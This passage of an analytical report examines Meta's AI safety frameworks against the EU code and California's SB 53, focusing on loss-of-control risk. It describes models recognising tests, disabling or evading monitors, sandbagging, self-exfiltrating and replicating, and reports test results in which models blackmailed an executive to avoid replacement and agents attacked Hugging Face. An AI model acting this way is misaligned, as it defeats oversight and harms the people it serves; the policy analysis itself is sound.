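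The code covers general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Independent experts drafted it as a voluntary tool to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every company that provides such a model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm AKD.

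Yoshua Bengio, who had debated these risks with LeCun in 2019, was one of the three chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training a model. This threshold was low enough to include every frontier model of the time.

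Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Of these, Meta's 2025 framework left out loss of control, radiological and nuclear threats, and any manipulation other than scams.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might follow the code. METR defines loss of control much as Meta later did, and says its possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI systems by itself. This description covers all the dangers that critics had accused Meta of ignoring.

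A signatory must identify the risks of its model, estimate how likely and severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and reassess the model until they are. It also sends the AI Office a report on these risks before putting the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes. After that, it must report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

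The code doesn't set a threshold for unacceptable risk. METR notes that developers can define their own levels of risk, but thinks each risk should have at least one level beyond what the company's models can already do. In 2025, Meta dismissed some unnamed risks as theoretical, which would be a poor excuse under such a rule because it is meant for abilities that don't exist yet. But a signatory could set its one level for deceptive models and none for self-copying.

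The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company whose model can't complete even short programming tasks might therefore need only a fairly simple test. Meta could perhaps have used such a test for its early 2025 models, although its framework would still have needed a passage about loss of control.

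### Meta's refusal to sign

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's AI code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also said he shared other businesses' worries about "over-reach", according to a Reuters report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta had earlier accused the European Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025).

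Kaplan doesn't say in these quotations which measures he objected to. They may have included the ones on loss of control, but he could equally have been thinking of copyright, so his refusal is weak evidence of what Meta thought about misalignment.

His point about legal uncertainty is also less persuasive than it sounds, because Meta still had to obey the AI Act. By September 2025, the Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force, including those in Article 53, which applies to all such models, and Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. Commission guidelines that METR quotes require companies to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life. A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it does this, whereas Meta had to show it some other way.

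By not signing the code, Meta avoided committing to always assess loss of control. It could still argue that a particular model posed no such risk, but it would presumably have to convince the AI Office, and the code's drafters thought the risk important enough to make it one of only four that signatories must always assess.

### How California defined catastrophic risk

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Meta was less hostile to it than to the European code. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, said Meta and OpenAI signalled soft support for the law but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back American innovation.

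In their findings, the legislators wrote that advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and they gave loss of control as an example. They then defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

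- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The third item covers a model that escapes its developer's control and then causes a disaster, even if nobody told it to do anything wrong. The definition also includes risks from developing, storing or using a model, so it covers models that never leave the company. Meta's 2025 rules handled those models badly.

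Under SB 53, a developer has to consider the risk of a model copying itself only if the copying could foreseeably contribute to something much worse. If a model copied itself onto rented servers, paid for them with stolen card numbers, and did nothing else, it would have evaded control and committed what would be theft if a person did it, but the damage would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The legislators did not mention AI research automation, so it matters under SB 53 only if it contributes to one of the listed disasters.

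These laws and codes closed a gap in Meta's "net new" criterion, which might have left out an outcome that a competitor's model already made possible. SB 53 also has an exception for information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

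### What companies must do under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning.

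Such a company must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its response to serious incidents. The tenth subject is catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

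The company must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

A company can be fined for not publishing a compliant framework, breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident, or making a false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a ten-thousandth of the $14.8 billion investment in Scale AI that Meta announced in 2025, so Meta would probably worry more about bad publicity.

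### Whether the 2025 framework complied

Meta's 2025 framework was still its published safety framework when California law began requiring one on 1 January 2026, and Meta replaced it in April. Whether the framework met the law's requirements depends first on whether the law applied to Meta.

Meta's revenue was easily high enough for the law to apply, so the doubt is about whether it used enough computing power. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists Meta among the five to eight companies it thinks the law covers. But it also claims that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. That gap is hard to reconcile with AI Frontiers' statement that every frontier model had passed the European cut-off of 10²⁵ operations by July 2025, which would put them all no more than a factor of ten below California's threshold.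 Meta may well have crossed that threshold, or started a training run that would, while preparing the Muse Spark model it introduced in April 2026, but only its own training figures could confirm this.

If the law did apply, the 2025 framework only partly met its requirements. Meta had described its safeguards and internal decision-making in some detail, but had written little or nothing about other subjects.

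| What SB 53 asks a framework to describe | What Meta wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for radiological or nuclear weapons or for a model that evades control |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Outside experts take part where appropriate |
| Security of unreleased weights | Protection against hacking and theft for models rated high or critical; for moderate models, security depends on the release plan |
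| When a modified model needs a new public report | Nothing |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | "Response protocols", mentioned once in a list of example safeguards against misuse |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | Tests of whether people can break an internal model's safeguards, but nothing on a model that does so by itself |

The missing threshold for loss of control is the most obvious gap, but Meta could reasonably have defended it. The law covers only foreseeable and material risks, and the International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, so Meta could have argued that its models posed no such risk yet. It would have had more trouble defending the last two rows of the table, because even a company that thinks a danger is remote can easily explain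 how it would notice if that changed. The 2025 framework has no such explanation for internal models and no real procedure for incidents.

So if Meta was covered, the framework probably did not comply by itself. Meta could have filled the gaps in another document. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it announced a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Web searches turn up no equivalent from Meta. One may exist, but the law requires companies to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", so it should be easy to find. The change log in the 2026 framework lists no revision between February 2025 and April 2026.

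Meta may also have sent California its summaries of the risks from internal use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether Meta sent them.

Anthropic also benefits from keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law. The company says in its announcement that the policy will remain voluntary and will describe what it considers best practice as AI develops. A company that uses one document for both purposes could be fined for breaking any promise in it, which gives it a reason to promise less.

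### Whether the law came too early

People who think loss of control is speculative can object that legislators may have written a poorly understood idea into law and made companies spend time on it that they could have spent on better-understood dangers. Experts don't agree on how likely loss of control is or how to test for it.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a broader version of this complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. In his veto message, quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, he refused to settle for a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wasn't objecting to loss of control in particular, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then set up a group of experts whose June 2025 report helped to shape SB 53.

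The wording of SB 53 gives the complaint some support. The law doesn't define "evading the control" of a developer. An agent that switches off a monitoring program to save computing time has arguably done this, but its owner might call it an ordinary software fault. The wording will also be hard to correct, because California would need to pass another law, while Meta can revise its own framework at any time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model", but not to "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the phrase.

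However, neither text requires anyone to accept a particular theory of how AI might escape control. Companies choose their own tests and thresholds, and under SB 53 they can change them if they publish a justification. A company that thinks the danger is remote can explain why and work on other things. The $1 billion or 50-person minimum also limits the effect of vague wording, because a trivial malfunction won't count no matter how broadly a court reads "control".

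The leading closed developers already covered some of these dangers in their own policies, so legislators were not far ahead of the industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

The complaint would be much stronger against a law that set a numerical limit on, for example, how often a model may deceive its testers, because nobody knows what that number should be. A duty to look for the problem and describe the results is easier to defend, because it should produce some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

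Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack would not have to be reported under that rule. It might still have to be reported if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but only if they did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the early warnings that would help settle the argument about loss of control could therefore go unreported.

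## What Meta added in April 2026 and what it left without a threshold

Meta dated its 2026 framework 7 April and announced it the next day, about three months after California's law took effect. The framework kept the three risk levels and, with some rewording, the six outcomes from 2025. It also added loss of control as a third domain, with rules that work differently from those for weapons and hacking.

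The April text seems to be the latest available. Web searches return no document published under the name "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which Meta used in October. That month, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that the company's newest model card still covered the same three domains. If Meta has rewritten the framework, it has probably kept loss of control as a domain.

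### Two ways to lose control

For weapons and cyberattacks, Meta starts with a disaster and works out which abilities would make it possible. It couldn't easily do that for loss of control, because nobody can list everything an uncontrolled AI system might do. Instead, Meta looked at how people now control AI systems and treated the failure of those controls as the outcome to prevent. Its researchers had found that many routes to disaster depend on the same few failures. For example, a system would have to evade monitoring whether it was stealing money or sabotaging its successor.

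Meta assumes that losing control of a system would eventually lead to catastrophe, because it considers it unrealistic to expect an uncontrolled system to work as intended forever. This assumption lets Meta set a threshold well before any disaster. It also avoids the main difficulty with Meta's plausibility criterion, because testers can simulate a model evading a monitor.

Meta chose two means of control it thought it could measure: testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. It described two threat scenarios for each.

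| What people lose | How it might happen | Abilities Meta looks for |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to evaluate safety before deployment | AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them | Doing an AI researcher's work without help |
| The ability to evaluate safety before deployment | A model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use | Recognising a test and adapting to it |
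| The ability to monitor behaviour in operation | A model disables or corrupts its monitors | Recognising monitoring and interfering with it |
| The ability to monitor behaviour in operation | A model changes its behaviour to evade its monitors | Recognising monitoring and appearing to obey the rules |

In 2025, Meta treated deception only as something that could make its measurements inaccurate. Under the new rules, a model's ability to deceive testers can raise the model's risk rating.

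Meta included research automation because evaluators might not keep up with faster research, a risk that exists even if no model deceives anyone. This is a good answer to the objection that faster research harms nobody by itself.

Meta defined the sabotage scenario rather narrowly, as a model disabling its monitors "to reduce oversight and accomplish its objectives". An agent that switches off a monitoring program to save computing time, as in the earlier example, might not count because it isn't trying to avoid oversight, even though its owners could no longer monitor it.

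### Two rounds of tests

Meta first gives a model fairly simple tasks, which it calls capability checkpoints. If the model reaches any of them, it goes on to "enhanced evaluation", with harder and more realistic tasks. Otherwise, Meta rates it moderate or lower and doesn't have to add any safeguards against loss of control.

In the first round, testers check for deception by trying to get a model to perform differently on a target test than on a comparison test. For monitoring, they check whether the model can work on a second, conflicting task without doing much worse at its main one. In the second round, they check whether the model can recognise tests or monitors and reliably get around them without anyone noticing.

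These tests measure what a model can do when testers try to bring the behaviour out, so a model could fail them without ever deceiving anyone unprompted. Google DeepMind's tests work the same way.

A model also counts as able to evade detection if Meta "cannot rule out" that ability with reasonable confidence. This is probably the best feature of the new tests, because it accounts for sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. But Meta doesn't explain how much confidence is reasonable, and it has no such rule for the research tasks, where a model could underperform just as easily.

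Meta also set no provisional rating for loss of control to cover the time between the two rounds of testing. Under its rules for hacking, a model that does well enough on the simple challenges gets a provisional high rating, and Meta won't deploy it as planned until the harder tests are complete. A model that reaches a loss-of-control checkpoint could have no rating while testers prepare the second round. This could be a risky period if Meta's staff were already using the model, since Meta itself thinks internal use may be as dangerous as any other kind.

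### The test for AI research

Meta's first checkpoint for AI research is whether a model can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Anthropic adopted a similar check in October 2024, with tasks of two to eight hours.

Meta doesn't give a success rate. Its section on propensity describes almost the same check but requires the model to succeed only "in most cases", which could mean barely more than half. METR's time horizons show how much the success rate matters. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time (its 50% horizon) or four times out of five (its 80% horizon).

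METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In March METR corrected an error, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. The full reduction would leave GPT-5 at about 171 minutes. If Meta's checkpoint only requires success in most cases, the best models had therefore passed it about eight months before Meta published the framework.

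An 80% success rate is much harder to reach. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, getting from 27 minutes to two hours would take:

log₂(120 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.15 doublings

2.15 × 4.2 months ≈ 9 months

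On this estimate, a model would reach two hours around the end of August 2026, nearly five months after Meta published the framework. The forecast is weak because it relies on one model, and others may well have reached two hours sooner. Meta also specifies a professional familiar with such tasks, who would work faster than a newcomer, so Meta's two-hour tasks could be harder than METR's.

Either way, two hours is a low bar for a leading model in 2026. That is reasonable for a first check, because if the bar is too low, Meta spends some time on unnecessary tests, but if it is too high, a dangerous model could get a moderate rating without closer examination.

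In the second round, Meta tests whether the model can complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who improves AI at Meta, "and/or" whether AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates. Meta doesn't say whether either result is enough or both are needed, and it presents them only as examples of what it will assess. Meta could act as soon as a model can do the engineer's work if either is enough, but if both are needed, it might wait until research across the field had visibly sped up. By then, its own staff could have been using the model for months.

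Meta's standard of one senior engineer is less demanding than Anthropic's current threshold, which requires either that a model be able to replace the whole research staff or that AI progress double. A Meta model could therefore reach Meta's threshold earlier. But Meta hasn't published the research tasks or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier.

### When progress counts as faster

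In a footnote, Meta gives one way to recognise a substantial acceleration. It would look for a model that saturates benchmarks (scores too high for them to distinguish better models) within six months of the benchmarks' public release. The model would have to do this in several areas, such as mathematics, scientific knowledge, multimodal reasoning and agentic tasks, and on at least two of the latest benchmarks in each area released within an 18-month period.

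Even the rapid progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, would not have counted towards Meta's test. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That rise took about 14 months, more than twice Meta's limit.

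Epoch found errors in FrontierMath and published a corrected set of problems on 12 June 2026. If the corrected set is a new benchmark, it lasted only about three months. The same result could pass or fail, because Meta doesn't say whether a revision counts as a new release or what score counts as saturation.

Even saturating a mathematics benchmark in three months wouldn't be enough alone. If Meta used all four of its example areas, at least eight benchmarks would each have to be saturated within six months of publication. Read literally, the footnote also requires Meta's own model to saturate them, so a benchmark published a year before that model appeared could never count, even if a competitor's model had saturated it within weeks.

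The idea has some merit. Meta is worried about abilities that emerge faster than anyone can evaluate them, and if new tests keep becoming too easy within six months, evaluators are probably having trouble keeping up. The idea also doesn't require proof that AI systems caused the acceleration, which Anthropic has found hard to define. But how long a benchmark lasts depends partly on how hard it was to begin with. And because Meta would need results from so many benchmarks, it could be slow to notice an acceleration already well under way.

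### How much misbehaviour Meta would accept

Meta also measures propensity, because a model that can deceive people won't necessarily do so. Its examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment. These examples apply once a model can do the two-hour software tasks or carry out a hidden malicious task alongside the one a user gave it.

MASK, the honesty test that xAI also uses, puts a model under pressure to lie. Testers might tell it to act as press officer for a company whose product it knows to be faulty. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answer to a neutral question, but not if the model is merely mistaken.

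A higher score means a more honest model, but Meta doesn't explain how it scores evasive answers. If it counts every answer that isn't a lie as a success, a model could lie 60% of the time and still meet the limit. That would be even looser than xAI's limit, which allows a model to lie almost half the time. If only openly honest answers count, some of the 60% would be evasions. That is less worrying, but the standard is still low for a model that might help supervise other AI systems.

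Meta doesn't describe the Agent Misalignment benchmark. Judging by its name, it may be the set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. In one of them, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The testers count how often the model blackmails the executive. If Meta uses these tests, a model could take the harmful option in half the runs and still be acceptable.

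The 50% limit has some value, because several leading models of mid-2025 would have failed it. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options, so these rates don't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work. But a model with access to a company's monitoring systems may need to sabotage them only once, and a limit on how often it misbehaves offers little protection against that.

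A low score can also be misleading. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. A model that is good at recognising tests could therefore get a low score on Agent Misalignment and behave much worse in use, which is one of Meta's own threat scenarios. Meta withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, which helps prevent the models from memorising the right answers, but a model could still work out that a new situation is a test.

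Meta calls both limits illustrative and says it may revise them. It treats the results as one part of a broader judgement, so a model that exceeded a limit wouldn't automatically be held back. Meta also promised to publish a "model spec" describing how it wants its models to behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. It will test how closely its models follow the spec and publish the results. Outsiders should learn more from these results than from two benchmark scores, although Meta hasn't set a pass mark for the tests.

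### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In its 2026 framework, Meta widened the list of dangers but softened its commitments on the worst of them. According to the change log, Meta replaced "Stop", its 2025 measure for models at the critical level, with "Develop with Mitigations". It also replaced "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations".

The change at the high level makes little practical difference. Meta had already planned to add safeguards to a high-risk model until its risk fell to moderate, and it still requires this before deployment.

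The change at the critical level is harder to interpret. Meta's table of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define that phrase. Meta later writes that it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is stricter in one respect than the 2025 rule, which allowed development to continue once a critical model's risk had dropped to high. Meta adds that the tight limits on access to a critical model's weights would be "functionally incompatible" with continued active development. So Meta might still have to pause if it hasn't met its conditions for continuing, but it no longer starts from a plain duty to stop.

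Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. A model now counts as high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. It counts as critical if developing it further could do the same, or if it meets the older "uniquely enable" test, which Meta kept as an alternative. The new test resolves most of the Center for AI Policy's objection that two companies with equally dangerous models could each avoid the critical rating because of the other. It also suits loss of control much better than the old test did.

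Under the 2025 rules, Meta could have published a model that automates AI research but doesn't help criminals. Such a model would now pass the two-hour checkpoint and go on to the second round. If Meta then concluded that the model contributed substantially to the acceleration scenario, it would use threat modelling and a safety case to decide between a high and a critical rating. Meta couldn't publish the weights until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

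This is a big improvement, but it has two weak points. Meta gives a model a high rating only if it decides that the model could help new abilities develop faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta could argue that the model also speeds up evaluation, so the testers will keep pace. That might be true, but the company would be relying on the model to help check the next one.

The other weak point is that Meta has no standard for judging whether safeguards against loss of control are good enough. It gives an example of such a standard for biological weapons: a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack its safeguards. For loss of control, Meta's near-term plans are to detect worrying behaviour better, prepare safety cases, keep models easy to monitor and track how automated research affects the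 pace of AI progress. These are sensible projects, but Meta doesn't say what result would make a research model safe to release.

It is also unclear how the rules apply inside the company. Meta's definition of deployment includes models that only its own staff can use, so on a plain reading Meta would need safeguards before giving a high-risk research model to its researchers. But Meta also says that some requirements don't apply to every type of deployment. It promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate".

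The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk make most of these decisions. They assign a model's rating, and the chief AI officer must approve deployment. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) identified Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer in July, so the person running Meta's effort to catch up with its competitors also decides whether a model is safe to deploy. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officials, which could make it awkward to report either of them.

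### Replication, escape and human oversight

Meta placed several other dangers in a section on "emerging" outcomes. It thinks these dangers could be catastrophic and deserve investigation now, but it considers the tests for them too immature to use. The dangers have no threshold, so they can't raise a model's rating.

Two of these outcomes concern control. The first, which Meta calls the loss of the ability to contain AI, includes self-exfiltration, in which a model exploits security flaws to get its own weights out of the company, and the acquisition of money, computing power or other resources. Meta lists autonomous replication as one way of acquiring resources. The second is the loss of human oversight, which could happen gradually as AI systems produce more than people can review and supervisors forget how to do the work themselves.

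Meta has a fairly good case for waiting to set a threshold for human oversight. Skills fade over years and across whole organisations, and nobody can predict that by testing one model for a week. Meta could survey its staff to see how often they overrule an AI system or whether they could do its work without it, but it would learn more about its own organisation than about the model.

The same argument is much weaker for replication, since OpenAI had already sketched suitable tests in 2023. The harm the copies would do is harder to estimate, but Meta now assumes that a loss of control will eventually lead to catastrophe. If it applied that assumption to escaped copies, it wouldn't need to predict what they would do.

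Meta sketched a test for another emerging danger, AI systems that control drones or other machinery. It described a sample outcome and a threat scenario, and proposed a simple way to rule the danger out. If a model can't fly a simulated drone across a street and land it on a particular piece of furniture, it probably can't do so in the real world. Meta could have written a similar test for replication that ruled out models that can't install a copy of themselves even when given the weights and instructions.

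Meta also said it left out nuclear weapons because attackers have more trouble getting the materials than the knowledge. Stelling and colleagues had criticised Meta in 2025 for not explaining its omissions, and this is the kind of explanation they wanted. For replication, Meta gave only the general reason that the tests are immature.

The other rules cover some of the danger indirectly. A model able to copy itself onto other servers would very likely pass the two-hour software checkpoint and be examined further, though none of the second-round examples involves copying. The cyber rules would apply if the model could break into well-defended networks. Under the rules for biological and chemical weapons, a model can also reach the critical level because of risks that arise before full deployment, including from its own autonomy or the theft of its weights. Meta also promises tighter control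 of access to the weights of high and critical models, which should make escape harder.

These protections all apply only if a model is dangerous in some other way. Suppose a model can rent servers with money it has earned legally, copy itself to them and keep running after Meta switches off the original. If it doesn't reach a threshold for research, deception, hacking or weapons, it gets a moderate rating. Meta's measure for that rating is now "Deploy" instead of "Release", but the result is much the same.

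OpenAI made a similar choice when it moved autonomous replication to its research categories in April 2025, so Meta's approach isn't unusual in the industry. Meta has said publicly that it considers the risk potentially catastrophic, but not what evidence would persuade it to set a threshold, so the risk could stay on the emerging list indefinitely.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was the first edition to grade Meta after it changed its framework. Meta got a C- for safety frameworks, behind Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C). Overall, it got a D+ and rose from sixth to fourth of the nine companies.

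The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, but thought its framework covered too few risks, didn't disclose thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment decisions. The complaint about thresholds is only partly fair, because Meta published numerical thresholds for software tasks, benchmark saturation, MASK and Agent Misalignment. It didn't publish any for the second-round tests of research ability or deception, which largely determine whether a model gets a high rating.

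Meta got an F for existential safety. This category covers how prepared a company is for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including its overall strategy, internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers, so the grade reflects much more than the new loss-of-control rules. Reviewers credited Meta with beginning to engage with frontier risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in the category, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies an F.

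In the index's summary, the institute reports that panellists judged constructive attempts across the industry "entirely inadequate", and it lists Meta's loss-of-control provisions among those attempts. But in the detailed findings, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what the panel thought of Meta's rules.

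Another reviewer made a more useful objection, that "detection is not prevention". The reviewer was criticising the use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a company's main safety strategy. The objection also applies to Meta, whose plans for loss of control consist largely of detecting, monitoring and tracking. Detecting sabotage early helps a lot if the company then stops using the model, so the strength of these plans depends on how firmly Meta has promised to act.

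The panel thought Meta had weakened that promise, and named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had retreated from pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported this, but noted that several panellists share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them is Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about off switches in 2019. Such a panel was unlikely to be lenient. Still, Meta's own public change log supports its point about pausing, although the text around the new rule makes the retreat smaller than the labels suggest.

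### Why Meta added loss of control

Meta promised to justify each update in its change log. The log describes the changes in some detail but gives no reason for adding loss of control. Meta's announcement of 8 April, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), gives only the general reason that, as models become more advanced, the company is evaluating how they perform with more autonomy and whether the controls on them work.

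The timing gives this explanation some support. According to METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as Meta's 2025 framework, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. A two-hour checkpoint would have seemed slightly out of reach then, but by April 2026 several companies' models had passed it at that success rate. Researchers had also published much more evidence of models recognising tests. These developments probably help to explain why Meta chose the scenarios it did, but not why it waited so long, since thresholds are most useful before models reach them. Meta's own new model didn't force the change either, because Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose these risks.

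New leadership is also a plausible cause. *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Bosworth as saying that after the public disappointment of Llama 4, Zuckerberg stopped treating AI as one bet among many and made it the foundation of the whole company. Wang and other newly hired researchers arrived soon afterwards. A company that tells investors and recruits it is building superintelligence would find it awkward to keep calling its dangers theoretical. But Bosworth was talking about catching up with competitors, and his account doesn't mention safety. Wang's strongest public warnings about self-improvement came at least five months after the new framework. He may have pushed for the change in private, but there is no public evidence that he did.

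The law's influence is easier to see in the text. In 2026 Meta began to define a frontier model partly by whether its training, including fine-tuning, used at least 10²⁶ operations, almost exactly California's cut-off. It added a procedure for incidents, assessments of internal use that it can send to the authorities, and protection for staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, a phrase very close to the wording of SB 53. The 2025 framework lacked most of this. The Future of Life Institute also linked the new frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching deadlines in the US and EU.

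But Meta set a threshold for AI research automation, which SB 53 doesn't mention. It set none for loss of containment, the closest match in its framework to the law's concern with models that evade their developer's control. A company that only wanted to satisfy California's law might have set a threshold for loss of containment and left out research automation.

The new rules also restricted Meta less than they would have in 2025. Meta was about to launch a closed model, so a threshold for loss of control no longer put the release of its flagship model's weights at risk. Reaching the critical level also no longer meant an automatic stop. Nobody at Meta has said that either change made the decision easier, but a company is usually more willing to add a rule when breaking it has milder consequences.

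The law probably best explains when Meta acted and why it added reporting procedures, while the progress of AI models probably best explains which dangers it chose. The change of leadership may have mattered mainly because fewer senior people were left to object. If Meta sets a threshold for autonomous replication in its next review, due by April 2027, that would be better evidence that the company is acting on its own concerns, because neither California nor the EU specifically requires one.

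## How Meta has applied the new rules to its models

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April (Kahn, 2026), after testing it under the 2026 framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, sets out the results. Meta rated the model, before safeguards, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower, so the new rules required no safeguards against loss of control.

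### The first round of tests

Meta doesn't list which of the framework's first-round checks Muse Spark reached, so readers have to do their own comparison of the scores with the rules. Most of the main scores come with a reference mark, which Meta treats as a guide rather than an automatic limit.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Meta's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | Software tasks that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | About 50% |
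| MLE-bench, 30 tasks | Machine learning competitions in which the model earns a medal | 15.8% | 60% |
| Instructed underperformance | Fall in scores on weapons questions when testers tell the model to fail them | 32 points | None given |
| SHADE-Arena, no monitor | Completing an ordinary task and a hidden one together | 36.2% | 60% |
| SHADE-Arena, with monitor | The same, without the monitor noticing | 8.8% | 60% |
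| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | 89.1% | At least 40% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions by an agent that faces replacement or a conflict of goals | 47.7% | At most 50% |

The framework's check for AI research tests whether a model can consistently complete two-hour software tasks. Muse Spark failed most of the tasks that take a person over an hour, so it almost certainly would not pass. An outside measure also suggests that it was behind its competitors at programming. According to *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, against 57 for GPT-5.4 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

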